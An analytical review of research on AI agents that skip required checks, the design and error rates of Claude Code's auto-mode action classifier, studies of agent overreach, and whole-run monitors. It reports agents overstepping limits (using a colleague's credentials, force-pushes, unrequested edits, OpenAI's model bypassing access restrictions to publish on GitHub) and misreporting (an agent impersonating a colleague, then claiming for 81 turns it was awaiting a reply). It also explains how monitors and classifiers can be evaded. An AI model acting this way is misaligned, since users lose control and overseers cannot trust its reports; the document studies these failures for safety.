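All of Rabinovich and colleagues' results come from simulated airline customers, and newer models have since overtaken all six that they tested. They chose the airline domain because its policy has many rules and its tools give access to most of the relevant data, so it also offers unusually many checks to skip. The behaviour has probably not disappeared, since *HANDBOOK.md* reported skipped checks in newer models in July 2026.

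The look-up that agents skipped most was get_flight_status, one of two tools that Rabinovich and colleagues added to the benchmark. An agent should use it, or an equivalent search, before moving a customer to a new flight, because the policy allows only flights whose status is "available". Adding the tool was reasonable, since an agent can't be at fault for omitting a check it had no means of making. But the original tasks were not built around this tool, and the researchers give no near-miss rate without it. Part of the headline near-miss rate may therefore reflect their change to the environment.

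Two observations suggest those cases are not an artefact. The detector accepts a flight search in place of the status tool, so a flagged agent had used neither. Anand and colleagues also found agents omitting a tool called get_flight_status in separately generated airline tasks, although their study used different models and its own checks. That tool accounted for 306 of the missing calls in those tasks.

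Rabinovich and colleagues describe a second pattern, which does not depend on an added tool. Before changing a flight, the agent is supposed to confirm that the customer's account holds a valid payment method for the refund or extra charge. Agents often relied instead on the payment method in the original reservation, which may no longer be valid. This mistake is easy to overlook in a trace because the agent did read a record that contained a card.

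### When an unmade check is redundant

A flag means that the agent lacked a fact that a guard needed, but sometimes the agent didn't need that fact. Suppose the airline allows a refund within 24 hours or with insurance, and a separate tool has already shown that the customer is insured. The age of the booking no longer matters, but a guard that tests the age first will still fetch it and find that the agent never looked it up. The fix is to have the guard accept either fact, and to flag the call only if the agent had neither.

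Tools that enforce their own rules, like the retail tool that Reddy and colleagues described, create a similar case. An agent that doesn't look up an order's status before using such a tool has skipped a step, but the tool still blocks a forbidden cancellation. If an agent skips the look-up before using a permissive airline tool, nothing stops it from issuing a refund on a false claim. A reviewer could reasonably prioritise the airline case, even where the written policy requires the look-up in both.

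Some facts can only come from the customer. The verifier in *PolicyGuide* applies a workable rule, which is that the customer's words establish choices and consent, but eligibility needs a tool result. If a customer says "yes, cancel it", that is enough to show he wants to cancel, but if he says he booked this morning, the agent must look up when the booking was made.

Other rules prescribe a method. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which presents AgentPex, a tool for finding broken rules in traces, describes agents that did arithmetic in their own text although the policy required a calculator tool. In its example, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. Of the 723 violations found in the same evaluation, 449 were cases in which the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in one message. That breaks the benchmark's protocol but need not affect the outcome. Counting these violations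 together with unverified refunds would make the refunds harder to notice.

An engineer can settle a doubtful case by changing the fact the agent didn't check and running the task again. For example, the engineer can set the date of K7M2QX to three days ago in a test copy of the booking system and leave the customer's message unchanged. If the agent still cancels, the look-up was necessary and skipping it was a fault. If something else in the run makes the agent refuse, the skipped check was probably redundant. The engineer should repeat the test several times, because an agent that checks in one run may not check in the next.

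Cases the detector misses are harder to notice than false alarms. The definition requires the look-up to come before the change but doesn't limit how long before. An agent may find a free seat, spend ten minutes discussing baggage with the customer, and book after someone else has taken the seat. The detector clears the booking because the look-up is in the trace. For facts that change quickly, the guard also needs an expiry time.

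### Counting calls instead of runs

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) adopts the near-miss definition but divides by executed state-changing calls instead of runs. *PolicyGuide*, by the same researchers, applies this measure to an agent with GPT-5.4. The count covers only successful runs on tasks that require a change, and it includes a call if at least one look-up required by the call's guard is missing. Without any added safeguard, 25.4% of the agent's state-changing calls in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail lacked a required look-up.

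The same traces can give very different rates by call and by run. Suppose ten runs succeed. In nine, the agent makes one change after a proper look-up, and in the tenth it makes six changes without any. The run rate is 1 in 10, or 10%, while the call rate is 6 in 15, or 40%. The retail figure may also include skipped checks that the tools perform anyway, so it's a poor guide to how many of those calls would have caused harm if one claim had been false.

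Counting only successful runs makes safeguards harder to compare. *PolicyGuard*'s verifier, a second model that reads the conversation before each state-changing call, raised the share of airline tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts from 46% to 58%. But 32.5% of the counted calls lacked a look-up with the verifier, a higher rate than without it. The verifier did not necessarily make the agent skip more look-ups, because the rates with and without it come from different sets of successful runs.

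In the telecom domain, the rate was 0.0% for the plain agent and for both systems tested against it. *PolicyGuide* attributes these zeros to the limits of the measure, which searches for earlier look-ups and so can't represent many of the domain's requirements. Many telecom rules concern the order of steps, or depend on what the customer has said, such as whether he is abroad or has accepted a price. Much of the repair work also happens on the customer's phone, where the agent can give instructions but makes no tool call.

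The researchers therefore wrote a separate list of required steps for telecom, with two of them working independently and then comparing results. The plain agent reached the right outcome in 79 of 160 runs but followed every applicable step in only 28 of those. The other 51 successes breached procedure, even though the near-miss count for telecom was zero. The airline policy has the same limitation to a smaller degree. Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of its requirements concern procedure, including consent, summaries and prior look-ups, and Rabinovich and colleagues exclude confirmations from their measure.

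### Missing calls as a share of failures

Anand and colleagues tested six models on 285 tasks in six domains, with five attempts at each task. Of the 10,895 checks that failed, 6,349 (58%) failed because the agent never made a required call with the right arguments. Another 18% were ordering rules that failed because their reference call never occurred, and 20% failed because the agent made a forbidden call. Only 2% failed because the agent made the right calls in the wrong order. Most of the tools with the most missing calls were read-only, led by a retail tool for item details with 615.

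The 58% describes the mix of failures, not how often they occurred, so it could be the same for an agent that fails once a month and one that fails every hour. A single omission can also produce several failed checks: one for the missing look-up, one for the ordering rule that refers to it, and one for the change the agent should not have made. Unlike the near-miss rates, this count includes runs that ended badly.

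Anand and colleagues also report a much simpler measure, the share of attempts in which the agent changes something before it has read anything. In the airline tasks, this ranged from 0% for Qwen3.6 to 31.4% for a small version of GPT-oss. An operator can compute it from the names and order of the calls, even if the trace stores no arguments or results. Qwen3.6 was also the strongest model in the airline and retail tasks, and the researchers suggest that reading first explains why. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of models that differ in many other ways.

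This simple measure can miss failures, as one of their retail examples shows. The customer wants to swap an item on an order that can no longer be changed. On all five attempts, Qwen3.6 made six look-ups and correctly left the order alone. Two smaller models fetched the order details and then tried to change the order, and failed every time. The measure passes them because they read something first. The details they fetched probably showed that the order could not be changed, since that look-up returns the order's status in this retail domain. Their failures therefore appear to owe at least as much to ignoring a result as to poor discipline in looking things up, which is how Anand and colleagues present the contrast.

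*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) casts the net wider still. Working on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, it counts a success as "corrupt" if the agent broke procedure, made statements that the data didn't support or misinformed the user, among other faults. The following figures all concern agents that skipped something or broke a procedure, but each is a share of something different:

| Source | What it counts | What it divides by | Result |
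|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues | successful runs with a skipped look-up | runs with a state-changing call, including failed runs | 8.6–17.3% |
| *PolicyGuide* | state-changing calls without a required look-up | executed state-changing calls in successful runs of tasks that need a change | 25.4% airline, 47.6% retail |
| Anand and colleagues | failed checks where a required call is missing | all failed checks | 58% |
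| *Beyond Task Completion* | successes with any of several faults | all successes | 27–78% |

The models, tasks and guards also differ, so the rise from 8.6% to 78% is not evidence that agents became more careless or that one domain is more dangerous than another. Even the two airline rates can't show whether GPT-5.4 skips more checks than GPT-5-chat did, because one rate counts calls and the other counts runs. A team tracking its own agent over time can avoid most of these problems by keeping the guards and search code fixed and storing raw counts of runs, successful runs, state-changing calls and flagged calls. It can then compute any of the run or call rates later, and recompute the old ones if it finds a mistake in a guard.

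## Checking each action against what the user asked for

A program can check the 24-hour refund rule, but deciding whether "clean up old branches" covers the branches on a shared server takes judgement. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes that judgement before the action runs. Anthropic calls this model a classifier because it sorts each proposed action into "allow" or "block". According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026, so the classifier's mistakes now affect a lot of ordinary work.

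### Which actions the classifier examines

Most tool calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code exempts file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder, as well as anything the user has put on an always-allow list. Users can review the edits through version control, though this helps less with files that version control ignores, which often include credentials. The classifier examines the rest: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations elsewhere on the machine and sub-agent launches.

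Always-allow rules could leave the classifier few actions to check. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands through. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broad rules it recognises and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

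### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the executable part of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out the descriptions attached to those calls and the agent's own prose, which could contain a persuasive but wrong justification, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the step earlier. It also strips out tool results, because they are the main way an attacker's instructions could enter the conversation.

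Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it often can't determine where a value came from. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that identifier by querying the cluster or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out tool results makes the classifier more resistant to planted instructions.

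For the same reason, this design could not enforce the airline's refund rules. In the run with booking K7M2QX, the classifier would receive a request to cancel that booking and a matching call that cancels it. The booking's age is in a tool result, which the classifier never receives. An airline would still need a guard that fetches the booking record itself.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts. The classifier now receives a repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes to it. It also checks whether a push (an upload of code to a shared server) would go to a public, private or trusted destination, because the destination can determine whether the push is routine or a leak.

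### How it reaches a decision

The classifier follows fixed instructions, except for three parts that customers can edit: which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. By default, the only trusted system is the repository the agent is working in. More than twenty default block rules cover irreversible destruction, data leaks, weakened security, untrusted code and credentials, and changes to other people's systems or jobs.

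For each action, the classifier checks the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. It is instructed to judge a command by its real effect rather than its wording, and to treat a chain of commands as one action. Before the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the classifier is supposed to evaluate what the script does.

In the branch example, the deletion is destructive and hard to reverse, and none of Anthropic's listed exceptions applies. The decision therefore depends on what the user asked for. The user didn't mention the server, so the classifier should block the command. If the user had asked the agent to delete those specific remote branches, the classifier should allow the same command.

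Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has put sending code or secrets to outside parties in a category that the classifier should never approve, even when the user clearly requests it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, as in a scheduled job, it ends the process.

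### A fast filter and a slower check

The classifier first outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If this fast filter blocks the action, the model processes the same material again and reasons through the case before making the final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the two stages, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.

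In March 2026, Anthropic reported error rates on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overeager actions let through | Synthetic data leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
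| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only turn a block into an approval, because it never receives the actions that the fast filter allowed. It can therefore reduce false alarms, but it can't catch anything that the filter missed. On the 10,000 ordinary calls, it cut the false alarms from about 850 to about 40. On the 52 overeager actions, it raised the number let through from between three and four to about nine. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it is presumably an average over repeated tests.)

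Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare overeager actions are. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in a thousand is overeager. In 100,000 calls, the two stages together would block 83 of the 100 overeager calls and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be a real near miss. The filter alone would block 93 overeager calls and about 8,500 harmless ones, and users would probably switch it off within a day.

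A count of blocks therefore says little about how much harm the classifier prevented. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. If each call has a 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one in a session of 26 calls is:

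1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 9.9%

Gusto's blocks may still have been mostly justified, but somebody would have to read a sample of them to find out.

### When a vague approval passes for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. The request was related to that action but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other misses, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as permission for the new one.

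Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This isn't surprising, since someone who asks an agent to clean up a pull request expects it to change files, delete stray comments and probably reorganise some commits without asking about each change.

The classifier has to decide how much a general request covers, and reasonable people would sometimes disagree about that. A person had to make the same kind of judgement to label each of the 52 test cases as overreach, and the cases include only actions that somebody noticed. The 17% is therefore a rough rate for recognisable overreach, and 52 cases would leave a wide margin of error even if everyone agreed on the labels.

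### Work handed to a sub-agent

When an agent gives part of a job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's instructions come from the main agent. This is a problem for a classifier that relies on the user's messages. For example, the main agent might turn "clean up old branches" into "delete every remote branch that nobody has changed for 90 days". That instruction appears in the sub-agent's transcript where the user's request would normally be, so the deletion looks fully authorised.

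Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates work, while the classifier can still compare the new instruction with the user's own words and refuse the delegation. The sub-agent's calls then go through the same checks as any others. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a main agent in auto mode also overrides any permission mode set for the sub-agent.

When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case something it read redirected it. If the review finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a warning to the results before passing them to the main agent. The warning can stop the main agent from building on a bad result, but it can't undo a deletion the sub-agent has already made.

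### The comparison of flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with manual approval in real use. The company took sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had consented to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how severe any harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source code would score 10.

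Anthropic found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and ten serious harms, the two would be equally safe. But if the pipeline flagged 160 of the manual sessions and 400 of the auto mode ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.5%, almost the same as Anthropic's. This could happen if blocked attempts in auto mode often triggered a flag when nothing had gone wrong. There is no evidence that it did, but the published figures don't rule it out.

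Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so users who follow this advice will have more opportunities for serious harm in their manual sessions. But auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do damage. Only random assignment would remove both effects.

The grading may also undercount harms in auto mode. Auto mode's typical miss is an action for which a vague approval looked like consent. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will score some of these harms as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. The count for manual sessions would omit fewer harms, because the classifier had not already filtered out the clearer cases. Anthropic doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people.

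The company was also assessing its own product, in the post that announced auto mode as the default. A separate test with paid testers also favoured the classifier, which makes the direction of the result more believable. But we can't conclude from the flagged sessions that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

### Tests of the classifier by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

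This is good evidence that the classifier improved against deliberate attacks. But the 17% rate is for agents that were trying to help, and the August post gives no new rate for that set.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode on a public set of coding tasks in which an obvious way of doing the job causes harm. Harm still occurred in about 15% of the tasks, compared with about 20% when the same agent worked in a different set-up with no approval step. Wu and colleagues used Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash for the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna for the classifier, rather than Anthropic models, so the result is evidence about the design of auto mode more than about the product that Anthropic's customers use.

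They attribute much of the remaining harm to the fact that a command's text doesn't determine its effects, which is the same problem that scripts cause for traces. For example, "make clean" may delete temporary files in one folder and the source code in another, depending on the project's build file. A classifier that receives only the request and the command has the same input in both cases.

Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the system keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the earlier state. When Wu and colleagues put Caper in place of auto mode's classifier, with the same agent and the same approving model, harm fell from about 15% of tasks to about 10%. They were testing their own system, so this result also needs replication. Restoring a copy can't undo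 a message sent to another machine, so Caper runs commands without network access.

### How often agents overreach

Researchers outside Anthropic have mostly measured the agents rather than the classifiers. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 requests, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how far a mistake would spread. The environment and the correct action stayed the same, and the agents could act without asking for confirmation.

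Across five combinations of agent and model, 55.8–67.8% of runs touched the wrong object or went further than necessary. (In the abstract this is a share of all runs, but in the introduction it is a share of runs in which the agent acted.) Vague targets such as "the old one" were the main cause of actions on the wrong object. References to shared or production systems barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. Only one of the 32 versions was fully explicit, so the rates describe how agents handle vague requests rather than everyday work.

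In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model play the user and the tools from that point on. In one scenario the user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. GPT-5.6 Terra edited, created or deleted files anyway in 6 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. Anthropic's classifier has an explicit rule to treat "can we fix this?" as a question. But edits inside the project folder don't go to the classifier, so the rule would not stop most of these changes.

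A person who checked ten of these verdicts disagreed with three, because in those cases the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo kept their strict rule, under which any file change counts. The rate would probably be lower under a rule that allowed unrequested comments.

In another scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's credentials were accessible. Agents used them in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In some of the other sessions the agent never came across the credentials, so the rate among agents that did is probably higher. Across all 900 sessions in the study, about seven in ten received the lowest possible score for overreach.

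Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They describe each task with a contract:

A = (I, C, O)

Here I is the user's instruction, C is the set of results that count as completing the task, and O is the set of actions that go beyond the instruction. A run counts as overreach if it contains any action in O, whether or not the agent finished the task or did any damage. Four models in three agent frameworks overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual combinations of model and framework ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Actions that the researchers didn't list in O don't count, so the true rate on these tasks could be higher.

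Longer reasoning barely changed how often the models overstepped overall (19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and more cautious agents may simply ask more often. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, which a busy person might not do. Still, asking is the obvious remedy when a request is ambiguous, and agents consulted the user in only 31.8% of runs.

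Agents sometimes overreach by reading too much. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete within their authority, alongside a tempting shortcut that went beyond it. In one example, an agent that only had to draft an email also searched a manager's mailbox. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43–61% of runs, mostly by collecting data they didn't need. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but this isn't evidence of restraint, because it completed just 27% of the tasks.

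Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often overreach happens in ordinary use. They accepted a task automatically only if the agent took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. People who checked 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, so some of the overreach may have been hard to avoid.

*OverAct* (2026) distinguishes what the user's words strictly require from what the user would want, two standards that these studies tend to treat as one. It measures agents against the strict standard, which a program can check by comparing the tools an agent called with the minimum set for the task. Users would welcome some of the extra calls that this method counts. For example, an agent asked to book a dinner might check the user's calendar, and many users would be annoyed if it didn't.

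The framework around a model can matter as much as the model. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code with its permission checks turned off. Stating the scope of consent helped much less on their full benchmark, where the wording, the clutter in the folder and other features also varied, than in the paired test. With one of the models in Claude Code, the difference it made shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

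| Study | Situation | Runs with overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | operations requests, mostly vague | 55.8–67.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | tempting shortcut, most capable models | 43–61% |
| Zhang and colleagues | tasks based on documented cases | 10.5–26.6% |
| Qu and colleagues | harmless coding tasks with traps | 0.2–27.7% |
| Lim and Neo | user only asks questions | 6–31% |

Multiplying one of these rates by the classifier's 17% would not show how much overreach gets past auto mode. Many of the actions in these studies are file reads or edits inside a project, which Claude Code doesn't send to the classifier. The others may be easier or harder to judge than the 52 actions that Anthropic's employees happened to catch.

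Real sessions give a lower figure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from public code repositories and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 38.33% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and in 10.20% it had gone beyond the stated scope on its own initiative. The 10.20% is about 1,640 episodes, or 8 for every 100 sessions, though the share of sessions affected is smaller if some contained several such episodes. Most episodes of all kinds wasted developers' time and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. The count is too low because it includes only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the chat. It would miss a deleted file that a developer restored without comment or hasn't yet noticed is gone.

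## Warning signs spread over many steps

Auto mode's classifier decides about one action at a time, and some kinds of harm are hard to recognise that way. An agent that has to share customer feedback with a team might search the customer database, read the emails it finds, save them to a working file and send that file through an outside email service. Each step seems to fit the request, but together they leak raw customer data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, use a similar example and define the problem formally. If a₁ to a_T are the actions in a run, the run has drifted when

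safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true for every t, but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule

Whether a judge passes a step depends on how much context it has. A judge that receives only "send report.txt to the team" has no grounds to block it, but one that also receives the file's history can stop the email before it is sent. Some of these failures are therefore ordinary wrong actions, but the evidence against them is several steps earlier. In others, no single step is wrong. For example, an agent that checks for a reply eighty times repeats the same action each time.

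### What only the whole run shows

Repeated attempts after a refusal are the easiest sign to count, and Claude Code already counts them, returning to the user after three blocks in a row. But a simple count treats good and bad retries alike. The agent that looked up booking K7M2QX again after a timeout was right to retry, whereas an agent that is refused and then tries another tool, account or flag to get the same result is working around a decision. A monitor should therefore compare what each attempt was meant to achieve and check why the previous one failed.

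Widening scope is harder to count. A request to fix one failing test can lead an agent to edit a shared library, then the programs that depend on it, then the build server's settings. Each edit follows from the one before, so a reviewer can see the widening only by comparing the edits with the original request. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating violations in runs without an attacker, counts scope expansion itself as a violation.

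An agent stuck in a loop can appear to be waiting for a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A check on the renaming could have caught that call, but the problem with the waiting is visible only over many turns. A rule that stops a run after ten turns without a new result would have ended this one.

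A full context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) does not seem to explain such loops. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of long-running agents, discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop, with no clear link to how full its context window was.

Agents usually drift from their instructions gradually. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this drift is hard to detect in real time because it grows out of actions that each look plausible. One cause is that when a conversation gets too long, the software often replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary omits "leave the production system alone", the agent can follow the summary and still break the instruction. A monitor therefore needs its own copy of the original request.

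An agent may also state a figure that no tool result supports. If it promises a customer $260 when the booking system returned $206, a reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the message with a result from several steps earlier.

### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one run, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request on GitHub, and circumvented restrictions on outside access to post its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the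 method and used it in their entries.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring access, the company built new tests from the failures it observed, trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

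OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had gone wrong. The safeguards caught considerably more of the wrong actions than before. The company judged all the misses to be low severity, although one of its examples had no effect only because the command timed out.

OpenAI gives no rates, so we don't know how many wrong actions the replays contained, what share the safeguards caught, or how often the monitor paused a harmless session. The company describes its first version as deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance.

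The replays also don't reproduce the original runs exactly. OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same wrong action again, because its output is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. When it doesn't, the replay can't test whether the monitor would have caught that action. Running the monitor step by step over the stored traces of the original runs would avoid this problem and show where it would have paused each run, though not what the user or the model would have done next.

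### Stopping a run before the harm

A monitor that reads the whole run still has to choose when to act. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, mark three steps in every unsafe run:

- s, the signal: the first step at which the risk is visible
- b, the boundary: the step that breaks the rule
- h, the last preventable step: the latest point at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm

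The signal (s), the boundary (b) and the last preventable step (h) always satisfy s ≤ b ≤ h. In the customer-feedback example, the signal could be the step where the agent copies raw emails into the file meant for the team. Reading the emails is not yet a signal, because the agent needs them for the summary. Sending the file is both the boundary and the last preventable step. If the agent instead queued the email to go out at midnight, someone could still delete it after the rule had been broken.

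Gu and colleagues compared monitors on 4,033 runs from five safety benchmarks. The table shows the two ways in which a monitor can fail:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 19.1% |
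| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

ShieldAgent misses the fewest unsafe runs because it flags nearly everything. Llama Guard 3 judges whether text is harmful, but an email with an attachment reads much the same whatever the file contains. Even the lowest false-positive rate here, 11.5% of safe runs, would be a burden in ordinary work, though benchmark runs often look riskier than everyday ones.

Most of the useful warnings came late. The smaller version of StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one action earlier in 29.4%, and two or more actions earlier in 19.5%, and it missed the rest. Gu and colleagues don't consider the earliest interventions the best, because they often stop actions unrelated to the harm or are false alarms that happened to fall in an unsafe run.

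Dhodapkar and Pishori report a much longer warning, averaging 3.7 steps. After each step, their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It converts these facts into a risk level and looks up how often earlier runs of the same type of task reached that level and later ended in a violation. In a test on 72 simulated runs, it caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs.

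The labels in that test came largely from the monitor's own rules, which can't check the contents of an email, so sending a properly cleaned summary after reading sensitive data could count as a violation. The type of task also explains almost all of the result. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before it starts would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). The published figures are therefore no evidence that the monitor can tell a bad run from a good run of the same task.

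### Monitors that learn from healthy runs

Having a second language model judge every step can cost more than the agent itself. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors that take less than a thousandth of a second per step and make no model calls. The basic version turns each step into 43 numbers:

- 32 form a rough fingerprint of the step's text, computed from its three-character sequences.
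- Four measure how uncertain the model was about the words it produced.
- Seven describe the action, including its type, how long it took, the length of its output and whether it returned an error.

A small network then predicts the numbers for the next step from those so far. Dubey trains it only on healthy runs, so an operator doesn't need to collect examples of failure. The prediction is usually close while the agent behaves normally, and the error tends to grow when the agent starts to loop or its tools begin to fail. For each of the three groups, the monitor keeps a running total of this surprise:

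Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the surprise at step t on a standard scale, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three totals exceeds a threshold taken from healthy runs. Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the threshold is 3 and every step has a surprise of 0.9. No single step comes near the threshold, but the total grows by 0.4 at each step and passes 3 at the eighth.

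Dubey inserted faults into live agent runs and tested the main monitor on nine collections of these runs. It caught 48–100% of loops, depending on the collection, and 66–86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five collections that had them. It caught at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document, because this hardly changes the agent's behaviour. No monitor of this kind caught slow drift, because each step was predictable from the one before and so there was little surprise to add up.

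False alarms are the larger obstacle to using such a monitor. In one comparison, it caught 54% of failures but also flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). If 2% of an operator's runs fail, these rates would produce about 11 true alarms and 170 false ones in every 1,000 runs. On another set of runs, generated with more random word sampling, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs.

A monitor calibrated on one model and then used on another flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its scores were no better than chance at separating healthy runs from failures. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its accuracy. The monitor's baseline for "healthy" is therefore specific to one model with one set of tools and settings, and an operator who upgrades the model has to collect new examples to recalibrate it.

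Somebody also has to decide which runs count as healthy. If they choose runs that ended well, the set will include some with skipped checks, and the monitor will learn that cancelling a booking without looking it up first is normal.

### Checks against tool results

Dubey also wrote checks that need no training or threshold. One uses the tool results the agent received to recompute the total it reported. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. A third tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return, so half a record from a weather service fails.

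The third check flagged none of the 1,825 healthy runs, so its false-positive rate on similar runs is probably below about 0.2%. It caught 46% of the runs into which Dubey had injected corrupted content and 44% of loops, but none of the other inserted faults. Of its 218 flags, 215 came within one step of the fault.

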